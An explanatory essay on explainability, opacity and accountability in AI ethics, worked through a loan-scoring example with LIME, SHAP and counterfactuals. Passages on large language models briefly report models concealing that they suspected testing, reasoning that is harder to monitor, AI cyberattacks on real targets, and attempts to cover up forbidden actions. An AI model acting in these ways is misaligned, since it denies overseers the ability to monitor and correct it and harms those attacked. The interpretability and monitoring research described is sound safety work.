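# Accountability, responsibility and opacity in AI ethics, and how they relate to explainability

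## What explainability and interpretability mean in machine learning

Writers on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) use the concepts of explainability, opacity, accountability and responsibility to discuss people's reliance on systems whose workings they cannot follow. Explainability is the degree to which people can get a correct and usable account of how or why a system produced an output. A system is opaque to a person who cannot access or understand what matters about it or its use. A party is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Responsibility is a looser group of ideas that includes causing an outcome, having a duty and deserving blame.

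Ethicists and policymakers often treat accountability, responsibility, opacity and explainability as a single problem. They reason that if nobody understands why a program turned down a loan, nobody can answer for the refusal, and that a more explainable program would fix this. Whether this follows depends on what an explanation of a machine-learning system contains. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI), who develop methods for explaining models and build models that need no separate explanation, have answered that question fairly precisely.

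### Models, black boxes and the people around them

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, usually called weights. To train one, a developer collects past cases, such as ten years of loans with a record of who repaid, and runs a procedure that adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match the records as closely as possible. The trained model can then compute a score for a new case from its figures.

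People call a model a black box when they can see its input and output but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to proprietary functions. Either condition can occur without the other, since a bank could keep a one-line formula secret and a laboratory could publish a billion weights that nobody can understand.

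The developer builds the model, and the deployer, such as a lender, puts it into use. The user, such as a loan officer, reads the output and acts on it. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The international standard for AI vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022) adds further roles, including partners and public authorities. These parties want different things from an explanation. A developer is looking for bugs, while a loan officer needs to know how far to rely on the output. For decision subjects, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, name three aims: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would bring a better result next time.

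### A loan refusal in numbers

Take a lender that approves applications at a score of 30 or more, where

score = 0.8 × income + 2 × years in current job − 1 × debt

with income and debt in thousands of euros. One applicant earns €40,000, has been in the job for three years and owes €10,000. The score is 32 + 6 − 10 = 28, and the lender refuses.

| Input | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant | Difference in points |
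|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€1,000s) | 0.8 | 40 | 45 | −4 |
| Years in job | 2 | 3 | 5 | −4 |
| Debt (€1,000s) | −1 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Score | | 28 | 38 | −10 |

The applicant is fictional, but lenders do use models of roughly this type. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which is closely related to the formula above, and gives interpretability as a reason.

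Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow a model's workings directly, and the formula is easy to follow. Lipton divides this transparency into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, as anyone with a pencil can for this formula. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, as when another €1,000 of income adds 0.8 points. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably settles on a single solution. A linear formula does not guarantee any of these. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs is harder to take in than a compact neural network, and that a weight can mislead even when it is easy to read. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for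 old age or immune deficiency.

If a model is not interpretable, a separate method can produce a post hoc explanation, which accounts for the model's behavior after the fact without making the model simpler. Explanations can also be global or local. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, as this lender's formula does. A local explanation covers a single output, such as this refusal.

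### What LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods compute

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure. Start from the case and generate many altered versions of it. Run each through the original model and record the output. Give each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the case. Then fit a short linear formula to the weighted results and read off its coefficients. Formally, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

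L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches the original model f, π is the closeness weighting and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

If the procedure were applied directly to the applicant's three figures, it would try neighbours such as an income of 41 (score 28.8) or four years in the job (score 30), and the fit would recover the weights 0.8, 2 and −1. With a limit of two inputs, it would have to drop one, and the fit would be only approximate. In their text example, Ribeiro and colleagues altered documents by deleting words. Their classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which were left over from message headers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME samples the altered versions at random, which makes the explanation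 itself uncertain.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the gap between this output and the average output among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from game theory, where Shapley values share out a joint payoff among players. Begin with no information about the applicant, so that the best estimate is the average score of 38. Reveal the income, and the estimate falls to 34. Reveal the years in the job and it falls to 30, then the debt, and it reaches 28. The contributions are −4, −4 and −2. For a weighted sum with independent inputs the order of revealing makes no difference, and each contribution is simply the weight times the distance from the average. In other models the order does matter, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

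φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out input i, and f(S) is the expected output given only the inputs in S. The factorial term is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only this one has three properties together. The contributions sum to the actual output (38 − 4 − 4 − 2 = 28), an absent input gets zero, and an input whose effect grows when the model changes never receives a smaller share. Three inputs make eight groups, and thirty make more than a billion, so in practice software estimates the values. It often does this by assuming that inputs vary independently, which is doubtful for loans. If people on lower incomes also tend to have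 shorter job tenure, learning someone's income changes the best guess about their tenure, and the split −4, −4, −2 shifts.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different. Wachter and colleagues give a loan example of their own, in which an applicant with £30,000 would have received the loan with £45,000. To compute one, they hold the model fixed and search for the input x′ that minimises

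λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the real case x. They raise λ until the output comes close enough to the target. For the refused applicant, an income of €42,500 gives exactly 30.

An extra €2,500 of income would change the decision, but so would one more year in the job or €2,000 less debt. Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured. If money is counted in thousands of euros, the extra year is the smallest change, at 1 against 2 for debt and 2.5 for income. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input among applicants. If the spreads are €10,000 for income, two years for time in the job and €4,000 for debt, the changes become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, and the income change is the smallest. In their tests on law-school data, searching with an unadjusted distance produced unrealistic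 grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. They also argue that several diverse counterfactuals often help a person more than the single nearest one.

A counterfactual also holds everything else constant, but in practice other inputs may change too. If the applicant gets to €42,500 by changing employer, the years in the job go back to zero and the score drops to 24.

The three methods explain the same refusal differently. The LIME coefficients make job tenure look most important, but only because the formula uses years and thousands of euros as units. SHAP gives income and tenure equal importance, and the counterfactual mentions only income. All three explanations are correct because they describe different things. LIME shows how steeply the score responds near this case, SHAP shows how the applicant differs from the average, and the counterfactual shows what would have changed the result.

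### When a neural network replaces the formula

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small calculating units, and its individual weights rarely mean anything on their own. One network that Wachter and colleagues trained had three inputs, the same number as the loan formula, but it had 941 weights, and listing them would not explain a refusal.

The three methods still work, since they need only inputs and outputs, but their results become harder to interpret. Suppose the network behaves like the old formula except that it subtracts three more points when income is below €42,000 and debt is above €9,000. The applicant now scores 25. Using the average applicant's values for whatever is still unrevealed, SHAP splits the three points evenly between income and debt, so the contributions become −5.5 for income, −4 for tenure and −3.5 for debt. The even split is a convention for dividing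 a joint effect, and a reader cannot tell from the three numbers alone that there was one. LIME's coefficients now depend on the width of the sampled neighbourhood, because a wide one crosses the boundary where the penalty stops. The income counterfactual happens to still hold, but an extra year in the job now brings the score only to 27.

Rudin proposes avoiding the network, arguing that for structured data with meaningful inputs, complicated models often predict no better than simple ones. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A three-rule model using age and number of past crimes matched its accuracy. Her argument also applies well to a credit score with a handful of inputs. It is less useful for images, where she grants that deep learning has brought major gains, though she thinks developers can build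 some interpretability into those models too without losing accuracy.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, a program trained on loan officers' old letters could write "we were concerned about your employment history" under every refusal, and applicants might well accept it, however the model had reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are legal, as when a judge takes an explanation of a reoffending score to be the model's real reasoning.

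Matching the model's outputs, which researchers call fidelity, is a weaker property. The rule "refuse anyone earning under €42,500" reproduces this refusal, but it would also refuse someone with an income of €40,000, five years in the job and €8,000 of debt, whom the lender's formula approves with a score of 34. If postcodes track income closely enough, a better imitation could use them and match nearly every decision, even though the formula does not include postcodes. Rudin believes this happened in the dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but the tool may have used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

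Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong a tenth of the time, nobody knows which tenth. Her argument applies mainly to simple models that stand in for complicated ones. A counterfactual makes a much smaller claim, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it once more, but it is an incomplete explanation. In the law-school data, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which showed that the predictions depended on it. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

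Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations lose information, and conclude that faithfulness should be judged by degree, according to whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or range of cases. Researchers can test faithfulness by deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes, or by checking that similar cases with similar outputs get similar explanations. Asking people whether an explanation looks right tests only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also want the same tests applied to models that developers advertise as inherently interpretable. Researchers had considered attention mechanisms, which weigh some inputs more heavily than others, inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on this.

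### One concept or two?

Researchers have never agreed on how to use the two words. In 2016 Lipton criticized papers for claiming interpretability without defining it, and he counted post hoc explanations as one form of it. Rudin distinguished the two words, arguing that interpretable models supply their own faithful explanations and that what others call explanations of black boxes should have a more modest name, such as "summaries of predictions". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), also objected to treating the words as synonyms. They defined interpretability as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, covering anything done to clarify how the model functions. They added that whether an explanation is clear depends on its audience. In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg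 used the words interchangeably and said so in a footnote.

Ten years after Lipton's complaint, Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds three views. Some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, others think that explainable models are interpretable but that not all interpretable models are explainable, and many draw no distinction. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey with almost the same title as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' paper, describes the difference but then uses the terms loosely. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) draws on interviews with practitioners and researchers, in which explainability came across as the broader term and most participants wanted common definitions.

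Standards bodies have tried to define these terms. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC (2025), a technical specification, uses "explainability" as the umbrella term for whatever "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". It reserves "intrinsic interpretability" for models whose structure or content makes their decision process intelligible, and notes that millions of parameters do not usually do so. This fits the distinction between following a model directly and receiving an account of it. Awkwardly, the draft also lets an explanation express information sufficient to pick the decision without assuming that this information affected the system, so an unfaithful account can still count as an explanation.

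### Explaining large language models

People now look for explanations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, mainly in the models' internals and in the reasoning they write out before answering. Research laboratories call the work on internals "interpretability", although the models themselves are hard to follow. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one module to turn a model's internal numbers into text and another to rebuild the numbers from that text. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested and did not say so. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Written reasoning is easy to read but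 may leave things out, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of such models towards nearer-term safety work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by a Google DeepMind team a year earlier.

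### What the loan arithmetic leaves open

The lender's formula is as explainable as a model can be, but the refused applicant may still have many objections. Someone decided that income, job tenure and debt should count, that a year in a job is worth as much as €2,500 of income, and that the threshold should be 30. The applicant can't tell from the formula who made these decisions or whether the criteria are fair, for instance to a person who changed jobs to care for a relative.

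The data can also be wrong. Suppose the applicant owes €8,000 and the €10,000 on file is a mistake. The correct score is 30 and the lender should have approved the loan, yet the contributions of −4, −4 and −2 still accurately describe what the formula did with the wrong figure. Such errors can be common. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the more than 130 entries that COMPAS requires, over half of all surveys will contain at least one error. An explanation that lists the debt figure gives the applicant a chance to notice the mistake, which is one of the uses Wachter and colleagues had in mind for counterfactuals. But it doesn't settle who has to answer for the mistake, which could be the clerk who typed the figure, the agency that supplied it, the loan officer who relied on the score, or the lender.

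## What opacity is

Opacity is a relation between a person and a system, so it makes little sense to call the lender's system opaque without saying to whom. The clerk who has the paper form can find the wrong debt figure in the loan file by comparing the form with the screen. The applicant knows the true debt but may never learn which figure the lender used, and the developer knows the formula but has never seen the file.

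### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers who write about opaque AI often start from a definition made for computer simulations in physics and biology. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process at that time. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge. The paper does not specify what makes an element relevant. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) suggests that in machine learning, an element is a step in turning inputs into outputs, and it is relevant to a person who can cite it to explain another step or the final output.

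Relevance then depends on the person's job. Zednik also uses the example of a loan system. A bank teller has to know what sort of value goes into each field and that the risk figure is the output to pass on. An engineer has to identify the variables inside the system that turn those values into the risk figure, and may need to change them. These variables can include weights, which would be useless to the teller.

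The word "every" makes the definition very strict. If one missing element is enough, a formula is opaque to a loan officer who has forgotten whether a year in the job earns 2 points or 2.5, and nearly everything is opaque to nearly everyone. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, builds degrees into the definition by saying that a system is opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Grasping such an explanation means knowing what caused the outcome and how the outcome varies with the cause. It doesn't require knowing the mechanism, just as people can understand a volume knob without knowing any electronics. By this measure, the system becomes less opaque to an applicant who learns that another €2,500 of income would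 have changed the decision, even if the applicant doesn't know the rest of the formula.

Humphreys also defined a stronger form, essential opacity. As quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), a process is essentially opaque to X if it is impossible, "given the nature of X", for X to know all the relevant elements. Zednik takes "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given a person's limited time, money and computing power. If that is right, methods that help people use those resources better can reduce essential opacity.

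Julian Newman has objected that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering, since programmers who build software from well-separated modules can find and correct its errors. Durán and Formanek (2018) reply in *Grounds for trust* that good engineering practice produces opacity of its own. For instance, a programmer who calls someone else's module usually has no idea how it works inside. Newman's objection is even weaker against machine learning. Zednik points out that developers choose the type of model and the training procedure but don't normally choose the values of the weights, so there may be no well-organised design to consult.

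### Secrecy, skill, scale and missing records

The remedy for opacity depends on why a person lacks the knowledge, which the definitions do not cover. In *How the machine thinks*, a study of systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms together with the scale at which people use them.

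Secrecy can make even a simple system opaque. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to an outside supplier who had intellectual property in it. Technical illiteracy is the reader's lack of skill. Even if the lender printed its formula on every refusal letter, some applicants would not know how to interpret a weight of −1 on debt. The usual suggestion is to teach people more about algorithms, but Cobbe and colleagues doubt that the public should have to evaluate the models that make decisions about them, especially as people often have no real choice about being subject to those decisions. Applicants can also rely on someone who has the skill, such as an adviser or a regulator.

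Burrell's third source is a mismatch between how these models calculate and how humans reason. It has at least two parts, and the first is size. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes people who are competent to understand a model in principle but can't in practice, because it has too many connections and weights. At one weight a second, it would take about 16 minutes to read out the 941 weights of the small network that Wachter and colleagues trained, and about 1,100 years to read out those of a model with 35 billion. The second part is what Humphreys calls representational opacity, which means that the quantities a network constructs internally may not correspond to any familiar concept. This would remain a problem even for a reader with unlimited time. For example, a network scoring loans might rely on some blend of income,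 debt and time in the job that no loan officer has a word for.

Cobbe and colleagues add a fourth kind, unwitting opacity, which arises when the people who design, buy or run a system do not think to record how they did so. Perhaps a manager at the lender set the threshold of 30 in a meeting where nobody took minutes. Two years later, no one can tell the applicant why it is 30, though no one is hiding the reason. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this partly to researchers' focus on models, which can make records of everything else seem unnecessary. They think systematic record-keeping could substantially address both unwitting opacity and secrecy. This seems too optimistic about secrecy, since a lender can keep excellent records and still refuse to share them.

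Too much information can have the same effect as too little. Cobbe and colleagues take two further types of opacity from work by Stohl and colleagues. Opacity is strategic if an organisation deliberately presents information in an inaccessible way, and inadvertent if it hasn't considered what the reader needs. A lender that answers a question about one refusal with 400 pages of system logs has disclosed a great deal, but the applicant may still not understand the refusal.

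### Creel's three levels

People can also know one level of a system and not another. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), describes three levels. Algorithmic transparency is knowledge of the rule that the system follows, which for the lender is the weighted sum and the threshold. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. For example, the lender's program might treat an empty debt field as zero, which nobody could tell from the formula. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. The mistaken €10,000 belongs to this last level, so an applicant who had studied both the formula and the code would still need the record of that run to discover it.

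*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the procedure for training a neural network is transparent in both its algorithm and its structure, and that students in a first course often have to program it themselves. The trained network, however, is opaque at the algorithmic level because nobody can state the rule its weights implement, and it is therefore opaque at the structural level too. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) draws the same conclusion from Creel's scheme. The run may be the easiest level to document, because engineers can log the input and every intermediate number of a single refusal even if they cannot state the rule that produced it.

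Knowing the training procedure also doesn't explain why training produced these weights and not others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this learning opacity. Researchers can face it even with full access to the learning mechanism, so limited access can't be its only cause.

### Deep opacity

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks an explanation. Opacity is shallow when a bank could find out why it refused an application but tells the applicant only that "the system has decided". In standard, or "black box", opacity, the bank's own experts don't know why either. Deep opacity remains even when the experts know everything there is to know about the system.

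Müller writes about privacy, and his examples of deep opacity are questions about data, such as whether a dataset is really anonymous or what someone could derive from it. The answers depend on analytical methods that nobody has invented yet and on other datasets that someone might combine with this one. A person's nationality usually reveals little, but if only one person in the data has that nationality, it can link everything else in the row to them. So when the applicant agrees to let the lender keep the file, neither of them can know everything it will reveal. Müller concludes that consent in such cases isn't properly informed.

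This ignorance differs from not understanding a model, and better explanations would do little about it. But people can limit what data reveal even when they can't predict it. Müller describes one way to do this, local differential privacy. Suppose the lender asks its customers whether they have ever missed a payment, and each customer privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails say yes or no at random. If 30% say yes, random answers account for 25 percentage points and truthful answers for the other 5. Since only half the customers answered truthfully, about 10% of all customers have missed a payment. A customer who has missed one says yes three times in four, and a customer who hasn't does so once in four. A yes therefore triples the odds that this customer missed a payment, and no future method can get more than that out of the answer. The technique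 suits statistics about groups but not decisions about individual loans, for which the lender needs the applicant's actual debt.

### Is opacity just the absence of explainability?

Suppose the lender keeps its formula as a trade secret. Its staff could still explain any refusal in a minute, but the lender has decided not to, so the applicant knows only the result. XAI methods can still help, because the lender could release a counterfactual ("with €42,500 you would have been approved") without revealing the weights. Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly for this reason. But the lender has to agree to release one, or someone has to compel it.

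A large language model with public weights is the reverse case. Anyone can download Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and inspect all of its roughly 35 billion weights. If a lender used it to assess applications and published its instructions to the model, very little would be secret. Yet neither the applicant nor the lender could say with confidence why the model had turned someone down. A system can therefore be transparent, in the sense that information about it and the people behind it is available, and still be opaque. Zednik, Creel and Vaassen, however, use "transparent" to mean "not opaque", so in their vocabulary a model with public weights may not be transparent. A lender that promises transparency could be promising to release information about its system or to use a system that isn't opaque.

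Now suppose that the lender publishes its formula with a worked example but refuses to say who approved the system or chose the threshold. The model is disclosed and understood, but the organisation remains opaque. Even a very good explanation of the model would not identify the people who made those decisions.

Opacity is broader than the absence of explainability. If nobody can correctly explain a model's outputs, the model is opaque to everyone in that respect. But a fully explainable model, or the people who run it, can still be opaque to some people.

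| Kind of opacity | Example at the lender | What XAI can contribute | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The formula is a trade secret | A counterfactual that leaves the weights private | Disclosure |
| Technical illiteracy | The applicant cannot read the formula | An account in plain words | Training, or an expert acting for the applicant |
| Mismatch with human reasoning | A network replaces the formula | Partial accounts of outputs and internals | More research, or a simpler model |
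| Unwitting opacity | Nobody recorded who set the threshold | Nothing | Record-keeping from the start |
| Too much information | The applicant receives 400 pages of logs | A selection of the inputs that mattered | Disclosure designed for its reader |
| Deep opacity | Nobody knows what else the file could reveal | Very little | Collecting less data, or adding noise |

XAI is the main remedy only for the mismatch between machine and human reasoning. It can help with secrecy only after somebody has decided to disclose.

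### Seeing a system, knowing it and governing it

The best-known case against relying on disclosure is *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford. They questioned the assumptions that people who can see into a system will learn how it works, and that people who know how it works will be able to govern it.

Either link can fail. The public-weights model shows that people can see without knowing, and the same is true of the lender's formula if the important facts are elsewhere. Suppose a manager raised the threshold from 27 to 30 in March because the lender wanted to issue fewer loans. The applicant, with 28 points, would have been approved in February. Inspecting the model could not uncover this, because the manager's decision was made in the organisation that uses the model. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommended holding systems accountable by "looking across them",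 at the people and institutions as well as the code. The link from knowing to governing fails if the applicant finds out about the manager's decision, or about the wrong debt figure, but nobody is obliged to respond.

Ananny and Crawford's argument shows that disclosure is not enough, but not that people can do without it. In the dispute over COMPAS, outsiders could not settle whether race played a part without seeing the formula. Looking across a system also requires a method. Cobbe and colleagues share this aim, but they object that attempts to pursue it are often piecemeal and that an incomplete record can mislead people about the source of a problem. Recording everything would create privacy risks and overwhelm the reader. They instead propose reviewability, which means planning records around the questions a court, regulator or other reviewer will need to ask.

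### Managing opacity

If some opacity will remain whatever anyone discloses, institutions have to decide how to manage it. In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, Herrera and Calderón (2025) propose a framework called LoBOX ("Lack of Belief: Opacity & eXplainability"). They distinguish accidental opacity, which has avoidable causes such as poor documentation or institutional secrecy, from per se opacity, which comes from the model's complexity. They argue that institutions should reduce the accidental kind and set bounds on the rest, for example by giving partial explanations suited to each person's role. When people can't understand a system, they should be able to trust the institutions that oversee it, much as they trust public health authorities about vaccines without knowing the biochemistry.

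In one of their illustrations, a welfare agency's algorithm rejects applicants without explanation. An audit finds unclear language, missing documentation and no way to appeal. The agency fixes all three, but the algorithm stays just as complex. In another, radiologists use a network that even its developers can't interpret. The hospital does not let it act alone, documents each diagnosis, and gives patients an explanation in ordinary language and the right to consult a human expert.

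The two kinds are harder to distinguish than these cases suggest. Herrera and Calderón count opacity about training as mostly accidental, but if learning opacity remains even with full access to the training procedure, better documentation will not remove it. Institutions also have an interest in describing their opacity as unavoidable, and the lender with a secret formula could cite the framework's title as an excuse.

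A more basic objection is that opacity undermines people's autonomy even when institutions manage it well. Herrera and Calderón reply that what matters is whether people can challenge the decisions that affect them, and cite Vaassen in support. But Vaassen's own argument goes further. He argues that an opaque algorithm does harm even if it is reliable, fair and trusted, and people can have its results double-checked. People plan their lives around decisions such as who gets a job, a university place or affordable insurance, and they can't prepare for those decisions if they can't find out what affects them. A right to appeal a refusal doesn't help next year's applicants decide whether to pay off debt or stay in their jobs.

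However, Vaassen asks only that people know which factors make a difference, not that they have access to the model's internals. A lender with an opaque network could therefore largely satisfy him by publishing reliable information about how income, debt and job tenure affect its decisions. LoBOX's partial explanations can include this kind of information. The two positions conflict only when no one can supply it, and in that case Vaassen's argument is a reason not to use the system for life-changing decisions, however good the oversight.

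### How far people understand large models

How much opacity is unavoidable depends on the state of research, and researchers currently disagree about how much is unavoidable in large language models. In December 2026, announcing Anthropic's change of priorities, Lindsey reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for these monitors is growing. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's researchers increasingly have to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

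Partial tools can be quite informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed text translations that let auditing agents identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, in some cases without access to its training data. The translations also revealed what a model had inferred about its user, such as gender or occupation. A lender that used a language model would have good reason to check for such inferences, which may not appear in the model's answer.

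Other researchers think the difficulty came from looking at networks in the wrong way. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the view, held by many, that neurons can't be understood one at a time because networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable on the most generous measure. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% have one main job when a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on what counts as a single job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output and finds that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts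 at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

The most detailed figures come from the public-weights model mentioned above, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on the model's neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is often unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

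If these results hold up, a model with public weights is less opaque to specialists than it was three years ago, although no one has disclosed anything new about it. But a list of accurately described neurons does not yet explain why the model refused a loan. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

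## What accountability is

An applicant who spots a wrong debt figure can make the lender respond only if the lender is accountable to the applicant or to someone else who will take up the case.

### Actor, forum and consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, either of which can be a person or an organisation. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wanted to establish whether European Union institutions were accountable, but his definition is now widely used. The kinds of explanation, questioning and consequences involved depend on who the forum is.

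| Part | The applicant as forum | A regulator as forum |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The lender, through its loan officer | The lender as a company |
| Duty to explain and justify | Say why it refused this application, and why those were good reasons | Show how it makes and checks its credit decisions |
| Questions | Where did the debt of €10,000 come from? | How many files contain wrong figures? Who set the threshold at 30? |
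| Judgement | The refusal was a mistake | The checks are adequate, or they are not |
| Consequences | A complaint, bad publicity, a lost customer | An order to correct the files, a fine |

The applicant's column is more likely to fall short of accountability. If the lender answers letters only as a courtesy, it has no duty to explain, and if the applicant can do nothing with a bad answer, there are no consequences. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, even if nobody imposes them, because this separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but are good at getting redress, and because a forum may also reward an actor. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Audit offices often expose waste and leave it to parliament to act, and an applicant with no power over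 the lender could likewise take the case to the regulator.

On this definition, a lender that publishes its formula is not yet accountable, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting customers before choosing the threshold is participation rather than accountability, which concerns what the actor has already done. However, an actor that expects to be questioned may behave better beforehand.

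Bovens also describes a problem of "many eyes", in which several forums judge the same actor by different criteria. For example, the regulator might be satisfied if only 1% of files contain an error, but the applicant would not be if their file were one of them.

### A virtue or a mechanism

In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning an actor's willingness to be open, fair and responsive, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning the arrangement through which a forum can call the actor to account. People who call for "accountable AI" often mean the virtue, which is the looser sense. This sense is also popular in politics. Bovens cites a survey by Melvin Dubnick of bills proposed to the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, which found "accountability" in the titles of 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term, though most of those bills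 hardly used the word again.

A lender can have the virtue of accountability without being subject to the mechanism, or the reverse. If its staff are conscientious, a lender might investigate every complaint though nobody could force it to. Someone who studies the mechanism would still find a gap in the controls on that lender. Another lender might refuse to answer applicants until a court orders it to explain itself, and someone who studies the virtue would find fault with its conduct.

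Accountability as a virtue is hard to measure, because people disagree about what accountable behaviour is and expect different things of different roles. Accountability as a mechanism is easier to check for, but more of it isn't always better. Bovens describes an "accountability trap", in which organisations under frequent scrutiny get better at satisfying their forums without getting better at their work. For example, a lender could learn to produce records that satisfy the regulator while still refusing loans to people it should approve.

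### Conditions, features and goals

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the mechanism to AI. They name three conditions without which it cannot exist:

- **Authority recognition.** Someone has delegated a task to the actor, and the actor accepts that it must answer for how it carries the task out.
- **Interrogation.** The actor is open to questions from outside. Answering only to one's own conscience does not count.
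- **Limitation of power.** The forum's scrutiny restrains what the actor can do with the power it has received.

They then list seven features of an accountability relation, each with a question, and illustrate them with a loan. A bank that uses AI (who?) to grant loans (what for?) may be accountable to a customer (to whom?) for its creditworthiness algorithm (about what?) because of discriminatory data (according to what?). The customer requests an explanation (how?) and may get the decision revised (what follows?).

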